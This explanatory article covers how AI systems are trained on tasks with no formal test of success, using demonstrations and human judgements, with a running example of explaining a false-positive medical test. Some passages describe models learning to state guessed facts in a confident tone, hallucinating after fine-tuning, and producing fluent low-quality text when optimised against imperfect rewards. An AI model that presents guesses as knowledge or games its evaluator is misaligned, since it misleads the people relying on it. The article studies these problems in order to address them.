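# Learning a task that has no formal test of success

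## What it means for a task to have no formal success criterion

To train an AI system on a task, developers need a way to measure how well it does. For many tasks a program can check the output, for example by running code on known cases or comparing the answer to a sum with the correct one. Nobody has managed to write such a program for tasks like writing a clear explanation, a tactful letter or a good short story, although people can do these tasks and can often say which of two attempts is better. Researchers have therefore developed methods that train systems on people's demonstrations or judgments.

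A formal success criterion is a test that anyone can apply mechanically to any proposed solution to settle whether it succeeds. A verifier is a program that applies such a criterion, like the unit tests programmers write to check code. Verifiers have driven much of the recent progress of language models (AI systems that read and produce text) in mathematics and programming. But much of the use of these models is outside these fields. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open-ended work such as creative writing, advice and explanation makes up 56.4% of use.

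### A positive test that is probably wrong

One task with no formal success criterion is explaining to a novice why a positive medical test can be more likely wrong than right. For example, a disease might affect 1% of people, and its test might catch 90% of those who are ill but give a false alarm in 9% of those who are healthy. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gave 160 gynaecologists a breast-screening version of this problem and asked for the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. He reports in *What are natural frequencies?* (2011) that 60% of them believed it was between 80% and 90%, and another 19% believed it was 1%.

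The right answer is about 9%. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill; the test finds 9 of them and misses 1. The other 990 are healthy, and about 89 of them get a false alarm while 901 get a correct all-clear, a breakdown that Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, set out in full. That makes 98 positive results, of which 9 come from people who are ill, and 9 divided by 98 is 9.2%. Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer from the percentages:

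$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.09} \approx 0.09$$

A verifier for the 9% answer is easy to write, but it doesn't check whether an explanation is clear. One writer may give the novice Bayes' rule and the three percentages, while another counts people out of 1,000. The verifier passes both because both arrive at 9%, yet Gigerenzer found that people understand the counts far more easily. He remarks that the format makes no difference to a computer program. A programmer could also check that the text stays under 200 words, mentions the 89 false alarms and uses short sentences, but a text could pass all these checks and still confuse its reader. Short of testing novices on what they have understood, nobody has a mechanical check for clarity itself.

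### Well-defined and well-structured problems

The distinction is about as old as research on artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, wrote *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, a paper on machines that solve intellectual problems, in 1952 and published it in 1956. He called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run forever.

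A machine that has a formal test of success can, in principle, solve any solvable problem by trying every candidate until one passes. McCarthy thought this procedure hopelessly inefficient, and compared it to looking for a proof by checking every possible English essay, but it requires no knowledge of the subject beyond the test. Without a test, a machine that generated explanations at random might produce an excellent one on the first attempt, but nothing in its program would identify it as the one to keep.

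McCarthy conceded that his definition excludes some worthwhile problems. These have "more or less satisfactory answers", and nobody can decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. Writing an explanation is a good example of such a problem.

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, considered a comparator, which is weaker than a test and only picks the better of any two attempts. A comparator alone does not make a problem well-defined, since it sets no goal and never shows that an attempt is good enough. But if its choices are consistent, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, then it defines progress, and a machine can do the best it can within a time limit. Minsky warned that the machine also needs some way of using past comparisons to choose its next attempts, or it gains nothing over trying everything.

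The economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon gave the fullest early treatment of this subject in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), which lists six characteristics of a well-structured problem. The first is that there must be "a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution", and a machine must be able to apply it. A formal success criterion is any criterion that meets this first requirement.

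Simon's standard example of a problem with no formal success criterion is designing a house. The architect starts with a budget and a rough idea of the client's needs, but has no definite criterion for judging a finished design, let alone a mechanical way to apply one. Composing a fugue is similar. Simon took this example from the psychologist Walter Reitman, who had studied a composer thinking aloud at work. At the start, almost the only requirement is that the result be a fugue, and the composer comes up with the others while writing it.

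Parts of such a task can have tests even when the whole does not. The architect's heating system, for example, has an exact requirement, which is to hold the house at 70 degrees when the temperature outside falls to 5 below zero. Simon called the design problem well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. Similarly, a verifier can check the medical explanation's arithmetic and spelling, but no verifier exists for the choice of what to tell the novice first.

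Simon did not think the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was sharp either. In chess the best move is well defined in principle, but finding it would take too much computation, so programs give positions approximate scores and choose the move with the highest score. That move may not be the one that wins. Simon even suggested that the world contains hardly any well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised. He also complained that "ill structured" is a leftover category, which tells us only what a problem lacks. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint when it compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify ones to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens.

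### When people can recognise success and when they cannot

The most important distinction among tasks with no formal test is whether competent people can reliably recognize success. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) drew the same distinction in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* by asking where a training signal, the information from which a system learns, could come from. They separated tasks for which an algorithm can produce the signal, tasks for which a human can produce it, and tasks "beyond human scale".

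A program can check whether a player has won a board game. It can also check a small writing task, such as stating in one sentence of at most 25 words the chance that a person with a positive test result is ill, by counting the words and looking for the figure.

Driving well has no formal success criterion, but a person can watch and judge. A person can also judge an explanation of a test result to a novice. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Paul Christiano's proposal on Arbital for training a system to do a task in a human-like way without a formal test, uses an explanatory document as its example. The proposal assumes that a learning algorithm can tell successful attempts from failures.

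Christiano and colleagues give economic policy and the design of a transit system as examples of tasks beyond human scale. A comparable writing task would be a report advising a government whether to screen its whole population for a disease. The report might rest on hundreds of studies, more than one reader could check, and the effects on public health would take years to appear.

Psychologists who study creativity have relied for decades on people's ability to recognise good work without a checklist. In their Consensual Assessment Technique, experts rate a set of stories, poems or collages privately, with no instructions and no discussion. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, put the usual agreement between the judges at 0.80 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the figure rises with the size of the panel. They also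 had ten experienced writers and a group of college students rate 205 short stories that students had each written in ten minutes. The college students agreed with one another much less than the writers did, and the correlation between the two groups' ratings was only 0.71.

*Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (Jones and Alcock, 2013) reports a similar result for a task closer to explanation than creative work is. Mathematics undergraduates compared pairs of one another's written answers on calculus without marking criteria, and their assessments were consistent and agreed well with those of experts.

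However, evaluators have to be competent at the particular task they are judging. Before Gigerenzer's lesson, most of his gynaecologists might well have rejected a correct explanation of the screening result and approved one that ended at 90%. With those evaluators, the task would be closer to the cases where people cannot recognise success. After a single session, 87% of them could work out the answer, so the task would move back towards the cases where people can recognise it. A task's position therefore depends partly on who is judging.

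Other papers classify tasks differently. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, classifies them by whether the available information settles the answer. Formal proofs are "fully verifiable". A medical diagnosis is "ideally verifiable", because further tests could settle it. Creative writing and open-ended advice are "unverifiable", because what counts as correct depends on readers and their tastes, and no extra information removes that dependence. People may still agree closely about a piece of writing that is unverifiable in this sense. *benchmarking real work* (2026) separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but whose achievement is hard to check. "Clear to a novice" is a slightly unclear goal, because it doesn't specify which novice. The screening report has a fairly definite goal, better health at an acceptable cost, but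 it is hard to check whether the report achieves it.

### Why recognising good work can be easier than producing it

Someone who could never write a good explanation of false alarms may still be able to pick the better of two explanations. The psychologist David Perkins, quoted by Kaufman and colleagues, made the general claim that "critical abilities are more advanced than productive abilities". Training on judgements depends on this difference, because people who could judge only what they could also produce might as well produce it instead.

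One reason for the gap is the size of the search. A writer has to find one good text among an enormous number of possible ones, whereas a judge has only to place the texts that are already on the table. Motwani and colleagues turned this into a measurement. Let $\bar{G}$ be the average quality of a single output from a model, and let $\bar{V}^{(N)}$ be the average quality of the output that the same model selects from $N$ of its own attempts. The model has a generation-verification gap if, for some $N$,

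$$\bar{V}^{(N)} - \bar{G} > 0$$

In one test on short fiction, two small language models each wrote $N$ stories to the same prompt, compared every pair and kept the story that won most often. A stronger language model preferred the selected stories to single attempts more than half the time from $N = 2$ upwards. The advantage grew with $N$ and was greater for the larger of the two small models. Because a language model judged the stories, the results are only indirect evidence of what human readers would prefer.

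*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) warns that several different gaps between judging an answer and producing one go by the same name. Recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, checking a computation can be easier than performing it, and recognising beautiful prose is easier than writing it. Only the first two gaps can be measured cleanly against known answers. To study facts, the researchers trained models from four families on invented statements, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm the right answer before they could supply it. When the researchers then changed a fact and trained further, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well.

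For some tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking takes about as long as doing the sum. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet is easy to propose but takes years to evaluate. Preparation can make checking faster. For example, an answer key makes a hard mathematics problem quick to mark, but somebody must first produce the key.

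*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) observes that comparisons of producing with checking nearly always assume a given standard. Writing the standard is itself a form of production, and the writer may leave things out. The paper also acknowledges a contrary result from software engineering, in which language models were better at writing the expected results for tests than at telling which expected results were correct. Checking is often easier than producing, but anyone who means to rely on this for a new task has to confirm that it holds there.

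### Demonstrations and judgements

People can supply a training signal to the learner, the AI system in training, in two ways. A demonstration is an example of the task done by a person, such as an experienced doctor's explanation of the test result. The demonstrator is the person whose way of working the learner is meant to pick up. A judgement is an assessment of finished work, either a score or a choice between two attempts. The evaluator is the person or other model that assesses the learner's output.

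Demonstrations are detailed, down to the choice of each word, but they require someone who can do the task, while judgements require only someone who can recognise good work. A backflip, for example, is easy to judge but hard to specify. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes an early case in which a simulated figure learned to do one from about 900 human choices between pairs of attempts.

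A judgement carries little information. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) lists factuality, relevance, completeness, organisation and style among the things that make an explanation good, and points out that a single score merges them. An explanation with perfect arithmetic but a muddled order may get the same score as a clear one with a small mistake.

Judgements don't have to come directly from people. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) names three sources of reward for tasks without a verifier: human feedback, models that have learned people's preferences, and assessments by language models. The choice of source matters a good deal. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models optimised for writing without a verifier tend to produce fluent text of low quality.

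### How a learner uses them

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Its policy is the resulting rule for producing outputs: a probability distribution over whole outputs $y$ for each input $x$. Majumdar gives the standard formula, here with $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers inside the model:

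$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability of a whole explanation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the request and the tokens before it. Training changes these probabilities by changing $\theta$.

Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations. It adjusts the model so as to assign high probability to what the demonstrator wrote, by making this quantity small:

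$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y$ is the demonstrated text. Suppose the doctor's next token is "89". That token adds 0.69 to the sum if the learner gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the learner gave it a probability of 0.01. The penalty is larger when the learner gave the demonstrator's token a lower probability.

Reinforcement learning uses scores. The learner produces its own outputs, an evaluator or a verifier assigns each a reward $r(x, y)$, and training makes the highly scored outputs more likely. The aim is to raise the average reward:

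$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right]$$

In the version that Motwani and colleagues use, the learner writes a group of answers to one request, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If four explanations score 2, 5, 5 and 8, the average is 5. Training then makes the explanation that scored 8 more likely and the one that scored 2 less likely, and the two that scored 5 have no effect. The source of the reward $r$ matters because the formula is the same whether $r$ comes from a verifier or from a human reader who may make mistakes.

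Both methods raise the question of how far one policy is from another, for example the learner's from the demonstrator's. The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and otherwise its value can depend on which comes first. Suppose the demonstrator explains the test result with counts of people half the time and with Bayes' rule half the time, while the learner uses counts 99% of the time. With the demonstrator first, the divergence is 1.61, because the learner almost never uses Bayes' rule and the demonstrator often does. It falls to 0.64 with the learner first, because the learner nearly always uses counts, which the demonstrator also uses often.

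Supervised fine-tuning on many demonstrations reduces KL(demonstrator ‖ learner), the KL divergence of the demonstrator from the learner, which pushes the learner to cover everything the demonstrator does. In reinforcement learning from human judgements, developers commonly add a penalty based on KL(learner ‖ earlier model), where the earlier model is the learner before this training. The penalty discourages outputs that the earlier model would almost never have produced, however highly the evaluator scores them.

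## Copying demonstrations by predicting them

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is to collect many of them and train the learner to predict them. For language models this is the supervised fine-tuning described above, and robotics researchers call the same method behavioural cloning. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes it from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal behind the demonstrations. Behavioural cloning copies the behaviour directly, without anyone having to define success.

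One of the first successes of this approach was ALVINN, a neural network from Carnegie Mellon University that learned in the late 1980s to turn camera images into driving actions. It drove across North America with a single hidden layer of only five units. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) argues that copying people is a dominant way of training machines, though researchers seldom describe it that way. Object recognition systems, for example, copy the people who labelled the images, and translation systems copy human translators.

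### What likelihood training does with three good explanations

Suppose developers have collected $n$ requests and an expert's answer to each. Training looks for the policy with the smallest total loss:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\pi)$$

Here $L_i$ is the previous section's supervised fine-tuning loss on demonstration $i$, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner can represent.

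Suppose that 100 doctors explain the positive test result to a novice. Fifty of them count people out of 1,000, 30 use Bayes' rule, and 20 compare the test to a smoke alarm that goes off more often for toast than for fire. For simplicity, assume that doctors who choose the same approach write the same text. The learner's average loss is lowest, at 1.03, when it uses the three explanations 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If it counts people 98% of the time and uses each of the others 1% of the time, its average loss rises to 2.31. If it always counts people, its loss is infinite, because it gives zero probability to the texts that the other half of the doctors wrote.

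Likelihood training therefore teaches the model to give each of the three explanations as often as the doctors did, even if novices understand some better than others. A developer who wants only the counts must first remove the other 50 texts, which requires judging which explanations are better.

The result is a mixture of whole explanations, not an average of them, because each token depends on the ones before it and every doctor who began with "Of 1,000 people" continued with counts. But a weak learner that fails to account for its own opening may start with counts and finish with Bayes' rule, which gives the novice a hybrid that no doctor wrote.

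### How small mistakes grow

During training the learner always continues text that a doctor wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose it writes that 100 of the 1,000 people are ill, when the right number is 10. No doctor made that mistake, so the demonstrations contain no example of how to recover from it, and the next sentence may make the error worse. Researchers who work on text call this exposure bias.

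Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad the problem can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner departs from the demonstrator at a given step, measured on the situations that the demonstrator meets. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $J(\pi)$ the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then, with $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator's policy,

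$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can spoil all the remaining steps, of which there may be almost $T$. For a text of 200 tokens and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the learner would make 0.2 mistakes on average if mistakes did not affect later steps, but the bound allows up to 40.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that on some problems the cost really does grow with the square of the length. They cite a sequence-prediction example in which the expected number of mistakes is

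$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1 - (1 - 2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

Each term is the chance that output $t$ is wrong if one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip corrects them. With 200 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the sum is about 18. Most slips in an explanation do much less damage. A learner that writes "roughly" where the doctor wrote "about" can carry on as before, but one that gets the number of ill people wrong will also get the rest of the arithmetic wrong.

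Ross and his co-authors also proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. The demonstrator supplies the right next step for each situation the learner got into, the developers add these corrections to the data, and the learner trains again on everything collected. After enough rounds, the extra loss is about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong step can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a doctor can correct the wrong figure in the next sentence, $u$ is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the length. If the mistake can't be corrected, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra loss can again grow with the square of the length. In tests on a racing game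 and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

DAgger is laborious for a human writer, who would have to supply the next word at many points in the learner's flawed drafts. Another language model can do this easily. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the text and a teacher model supplies targets for the next token at each point the student reaches. Because the student learns from the teacher, this only helps with a task that some model can already do well.

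### When the penalty for length disappears

Later theory showed that plain likelihood training can also avoid the penalty. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate a theorem that Foster and colleagues proved in 2024. It requires the demonstrator's policy to be one that the learner can represent. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

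$$D_H^2(\hat{\pi}, \pi^*) \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi| / \delta)}{n}$$

The left-hand side is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the sum, over all whole texts, of the squared difference between the square roots of the probabilities that the two policies give to the text. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no text in common. On the right, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can represent. The length of the text does not appear on either side.

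If a score between 0 and 1 measures the quality of a whole text, the learner's average score is at most $D_H$ below the demonstrator's. Suppose the learner can represent a million policies, including the doctor's, and trains on 10,000 demonstrations. With 99% probability its average score is then at most 0.06 below the doctor's, whether the explanations are 20 tokens long or 2,000. (Real networks can represent far more policies than that, but the theorem extends to infinite sets.)

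This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. A constant error rate would add up to a large difference between whole texts, but the theorem rules out such a difference once there are enough demonstrations. The two results also measure loss differently. Ross and Bagnell add up the loss from each step, while the score here covers the whole text and never exceeds 1.

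The penalty returns when the learner cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, for example because a small model is copying a much larger one. Suppose the best policy the learner can represent is at a squared distance of $\epsilon^2$ from the demonstrator's. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that likelihood training can then choose a policy whose squared distance is about $\epsilon^2$ times the length of the text, up to a ceiling. They also show that any training objective that adds up losses token by token, including those used in methods like DAgger, has this weakness in the worst case. A different statistical method avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical.

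### The robot that copies only the failures

When a learner cannot match the demonstrator exactly, the closest imitation it can manage may be the least useful. Christiano gives an example in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

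The teacher would like the robot to stack slowly. But the teacher never stacks slowly and sometimes fails, so Christiano points out that by many natural measures the best imitation of the teacher is a robot that fails every time.

The numbers are easy to check if there are only three outcomes: a fast stack, a slow stack and a failure. The person's probabilities are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. If the robot always fails, the KL divergence with the robot first is

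$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{robot} \,\|\, \text{human}) = 1 \times \log \frac{1}{0.05} = \log 20 \approx 3.0$$

If the robot ever stacks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person has zero probability of stacking slowly. The table compares three robots on this measure and several others.

| Measure | Always fails | Fails 5%, otherwise stacks slowly | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
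| KL(robot ‖ human) | 3.0 | infinite | infinite |
| KL(human ‖ robot) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.593 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1.55 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Chance that robot and human do the same thing | 5% | 0.25% | 0% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences of the two distributions from their even mixture, and it matters for learners that train against a discriminator. On this measure, the robot's score improves steadily as it fails more often. Most people would want the robot that always stacks slowly, but it ranks last or joint last on every measure.

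Two of the measures, however, do not favour constant failure. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and it is 0.95 for every robot that fails between 5% and 100% of the time. In all these cases, an observer who sees one attempt and guesses whether it came from the person or the robot will be right 97.5% of the time at best. The KL divergence with the person first is infinite for all three robots, so it cannot rank them.

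All these measures treat the three outcomes as labels, so a slow stack is as different from a fast stack as a collapsed pile is. A measure that allows for degrees of similarity gives a different answer. Suppose turning a fast stack into a slow one counts as a change of 1, and turning a success into a failure counts as a change of 10. Turning the person's distribution into that of the robot that always fails then takes a total change of at least 9.5, compared with 0.95 for the robot that fails 5% of the time. But somebody has to choose the 1 and the 10, which means judging what matters about the task. Christiano's own suggestions also go beyond copying, since the robot could maximise a score based either on the person's inferred goal or on a rater's assessment of how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour.

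Something similar could happen with the medical explanation. A doctor might nearly always find an analogy that suits the patient, but on a bad day write only "please ask your specialist". A learner that cannot find such analogies could still write a plain, slightly long explanation. But the doctor never writes one, so the learner might instead write "please ask your specialist", which it can copy perfectly.

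### Does a better predictor solve the problem?

One reply to Christiano is that a good enough predictor of the person's behaviour avoids the problem. Likelihood training minimises KL(human‖learner), so according to this reply the learner will pick up every human behaviour it can learn, and will fail as the robot does only if it has too few examples or predicts badly.

The reply does not rescue the robot. The divergence it relies on is infinite in all three cases, so it gives no reason to stack slowly. In practice a learned policy usually gives every outcome at least a small probability. Suppose the robot's policy always gives 0.1% to a fast stack, and let $q$ be the probability it gives to failing. The average loss on the person's demonstrations is then

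$$-0.95 \log 0.001 - 0.05 \log q$$

The probability of a slow stack does not appear in this formula, because the person never demonstrates one. The loss is 6.71 if the robot fails 5% of the time and 6.56 if it fails whenever it does not stack fast. Likelihood training therefore pushes the robot toward failing more often. Better prediction would not change this, because the robot is limited by its arm.

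The reply works better for text, because a language model writes by drawing from its own predictions, whereas predicting a fast stack and performing one are different skills. If the model gives the right probability to every token the doctor might write next, it writes like the doctor. The theorem of Foster and colleagues covers this case. As language models improve, they come closer to it, and there is less that a demonstrator can write but they cannot.

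But even an ideal predictor may lack information that the demonstrator had.

### Copying confidence without knowledge

A doctor who writes "about 1 in 100 people have this disease" has usually looked the figure up or learned it at work. A learner that trains on many doctors' explanations of medical tests learns that they include such a figure and state it without hedging. It will do the same when it has to explain a test for a disease it knows little about.

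*behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why this follows from the training objective. Let $h$ be a fact that the demonstrator knows and the learner does not. The best prediction of the demonstrator's text $y$ averages over the possible facts:

$$P(y) = \sum_h P(h)\, P(y \mid h)$$

Drawing a text from this distribution is equivalent to guessing a fact at random according to the learner's beliefs, then writing as someone who knew it to be true. Suppose the learner gives 50% probability to the disease affecting 1 in 100 people, 30% to 1 in 1,000 and 20% to 1 in 10. It will write each figure that often, always in the same confident tone, so the novice cannot tell from the wording that the figure was a guess. With the test from the earlier example, these figures would give a person with a positive result a 9%, 1% or 53% chance of being ill, respectively.

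The reply about better predictors is harder to apply here, because the learner already predicts as well as its information allows. It should ask for the figure or admit that it does not know, but the doctors had no reason to do either, so the demonstrations include no examples of either. The same problem can arise even when the learner has all the facts. A learner that is worse than the demonstrator at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely, because it copies how often the demonstrator used one.

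Experiments on language models support part of this account. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the others. As it eventually learned them, its tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods fluently) rose linearly.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried removing such facts from the demonstrations. They started with 3,468 human-written conversations and split the answers into single claims. For each factual claim, they asked the untrained model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions and sampled two answers to each. If the model could not recall the claim consistently, a second model rewrote the demonstration without it. The filter kept about 79% of the factual claims.

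The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers and asked it for biographies of 500 people. A fact-checking system found support for 56% of its claims, compared with 36% after training on the original answers. Much of the improvement came from refusals, which rose from 4 to 252 of the 500 requests. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the model trained on the original answers had made things up. The number of supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. A model that says less but is right more often may well be better for a patient, although the experiment did not test that.

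*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives a partly different explanation for the errors, attributing them mainly to interference between new facts and similar ones the model has already stored. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It did not make these mistakes when the new places had codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb42", even after learning many new facts. If fine-tuning simply taught the model to guess, the form of the name should matter much less. The two explanations are compatible, because interference damages facts the model already had, while the biography results also concern facts it never had. The remedy for interference is to penalise the model during training for drifting from its earlier outputs.

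### Fine-tuning on authors' books

Likelihood training suits fiction better, because an invented detail is not a fault in a story. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The task was to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the passage's content.

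In the first condition, three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions as the writers and no further training. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o then described the content of each passage, and the copy being fine-tuned learned to produce the passage from the description. The researchers left the original passages behind the test out of the training data.

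Readers saw a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was better written or closer to the author's style. The readers were 516 college-educated members of the public and, as experts, the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. Together they made 10,920 choices. The table gives the odds ratios, with the approximate share of choices that went to the AI passage in brackets.

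| AI passages | Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Expert | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) |
| Instructions only | General | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Expert | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Fine-tuned on the author | General | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so it looks more dramatic than the corresponding percentage. An odds ratio of about 8 means that experts chose the AI passage roughly three times out of four.

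The experts clearly preferred the human passages to those from models that only had instructions, but they preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the human ones, strongly on style and modestly on quality. General readers already thought the instruction-only models' passages were better written than the human ones, and fine-tuning widened the gap. However, the general readers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the quality of the fine-tuned passages was 0.12, compared with 0.67 for the experts.

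Fine-tuning also removed many of the features that make AI writing recognizable. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the passages from models that were only given instructions and 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, the number of clichés explained about 16% of the link between a high detector score and the experts' dislike of a passage. Afterwards, it explained almost none. How much an author had published made little difference to the result, and the median cost of training and generation was $81 per author.

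This is strong evidence that predicting demonstrations can be enough to satisfy expert readers on a task with no formal success criterion. The fine-tuning used no scores or comparisons from readers. But each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, and the passages were short, so mistakes had little room to build up. The prompt also supplied the content, so the models did not have to decide what to say. Someone writing an explanation for a novice does have to decide that, and also has to get the figures right.

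## Learning to pass for a human who works in an imitable way

A learner that cannot match its demonstrator may copy only the failures, as the block-stacking robot would. To avoid this, Christiano proposes in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, that the person demonstrating the task do it in a way the learner can imitate, while the learner tries to pass for that person. His example is writing an explanatory document of a given quality and clarity.

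The proposal builds on apprenticeship learning and generative adversarial networks. Both train a learner alongside a classifier that learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, but neither changes how the demonstrator behaves.

### Matching a demonstrator whose goals are unknown

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its main example. A good driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could say how much weight to give each one.

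They assumed only that some set of weights exists. Let $\phi(s)$ be a list of $k$ features of a situation $s$, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane, each with a value between 0 and 1. The demonstrator's unknown reward is a weighted sum of them, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy $\pi$ are the average totals of the features when the learner follows it:

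$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The expected total reward of the policy is then $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. If the feature expectations of the learner's policy $\tilde\pi$ are within a distance $\epsilon$ of those of the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$, then

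$$\left| w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu(\pi_E) \right| \le \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because a vector has length at most 1 if the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 1. The bound holds for every permitted set of weights, so the learner doesn't need to find out which one the demonstrator has in mind.

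Explaining a positive medical test can be treated as a single step, with no discounting. Suppose a developer records whether each explanation gives the number of false alarms and whether it contains an analogy. The doctor gives the number 80% of the time and uses an analogy 40% of the time, while the learner does so 78% and 43% of the time. The distance between these two pairs of rates is about 0.036. A reader who cares only about the number of false alarms will rate the doctor higher by 0.02, and one who gives each feature a weight of 0.5 will rate the learner higher by 0.005. Under any permitted weighting, the learner's rating is at most about 0.036 below the doctor's.

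To find a policy that matches the demonstrator's, Abbeel and Ng used the following algorithm:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is $\epsilon$ or less.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

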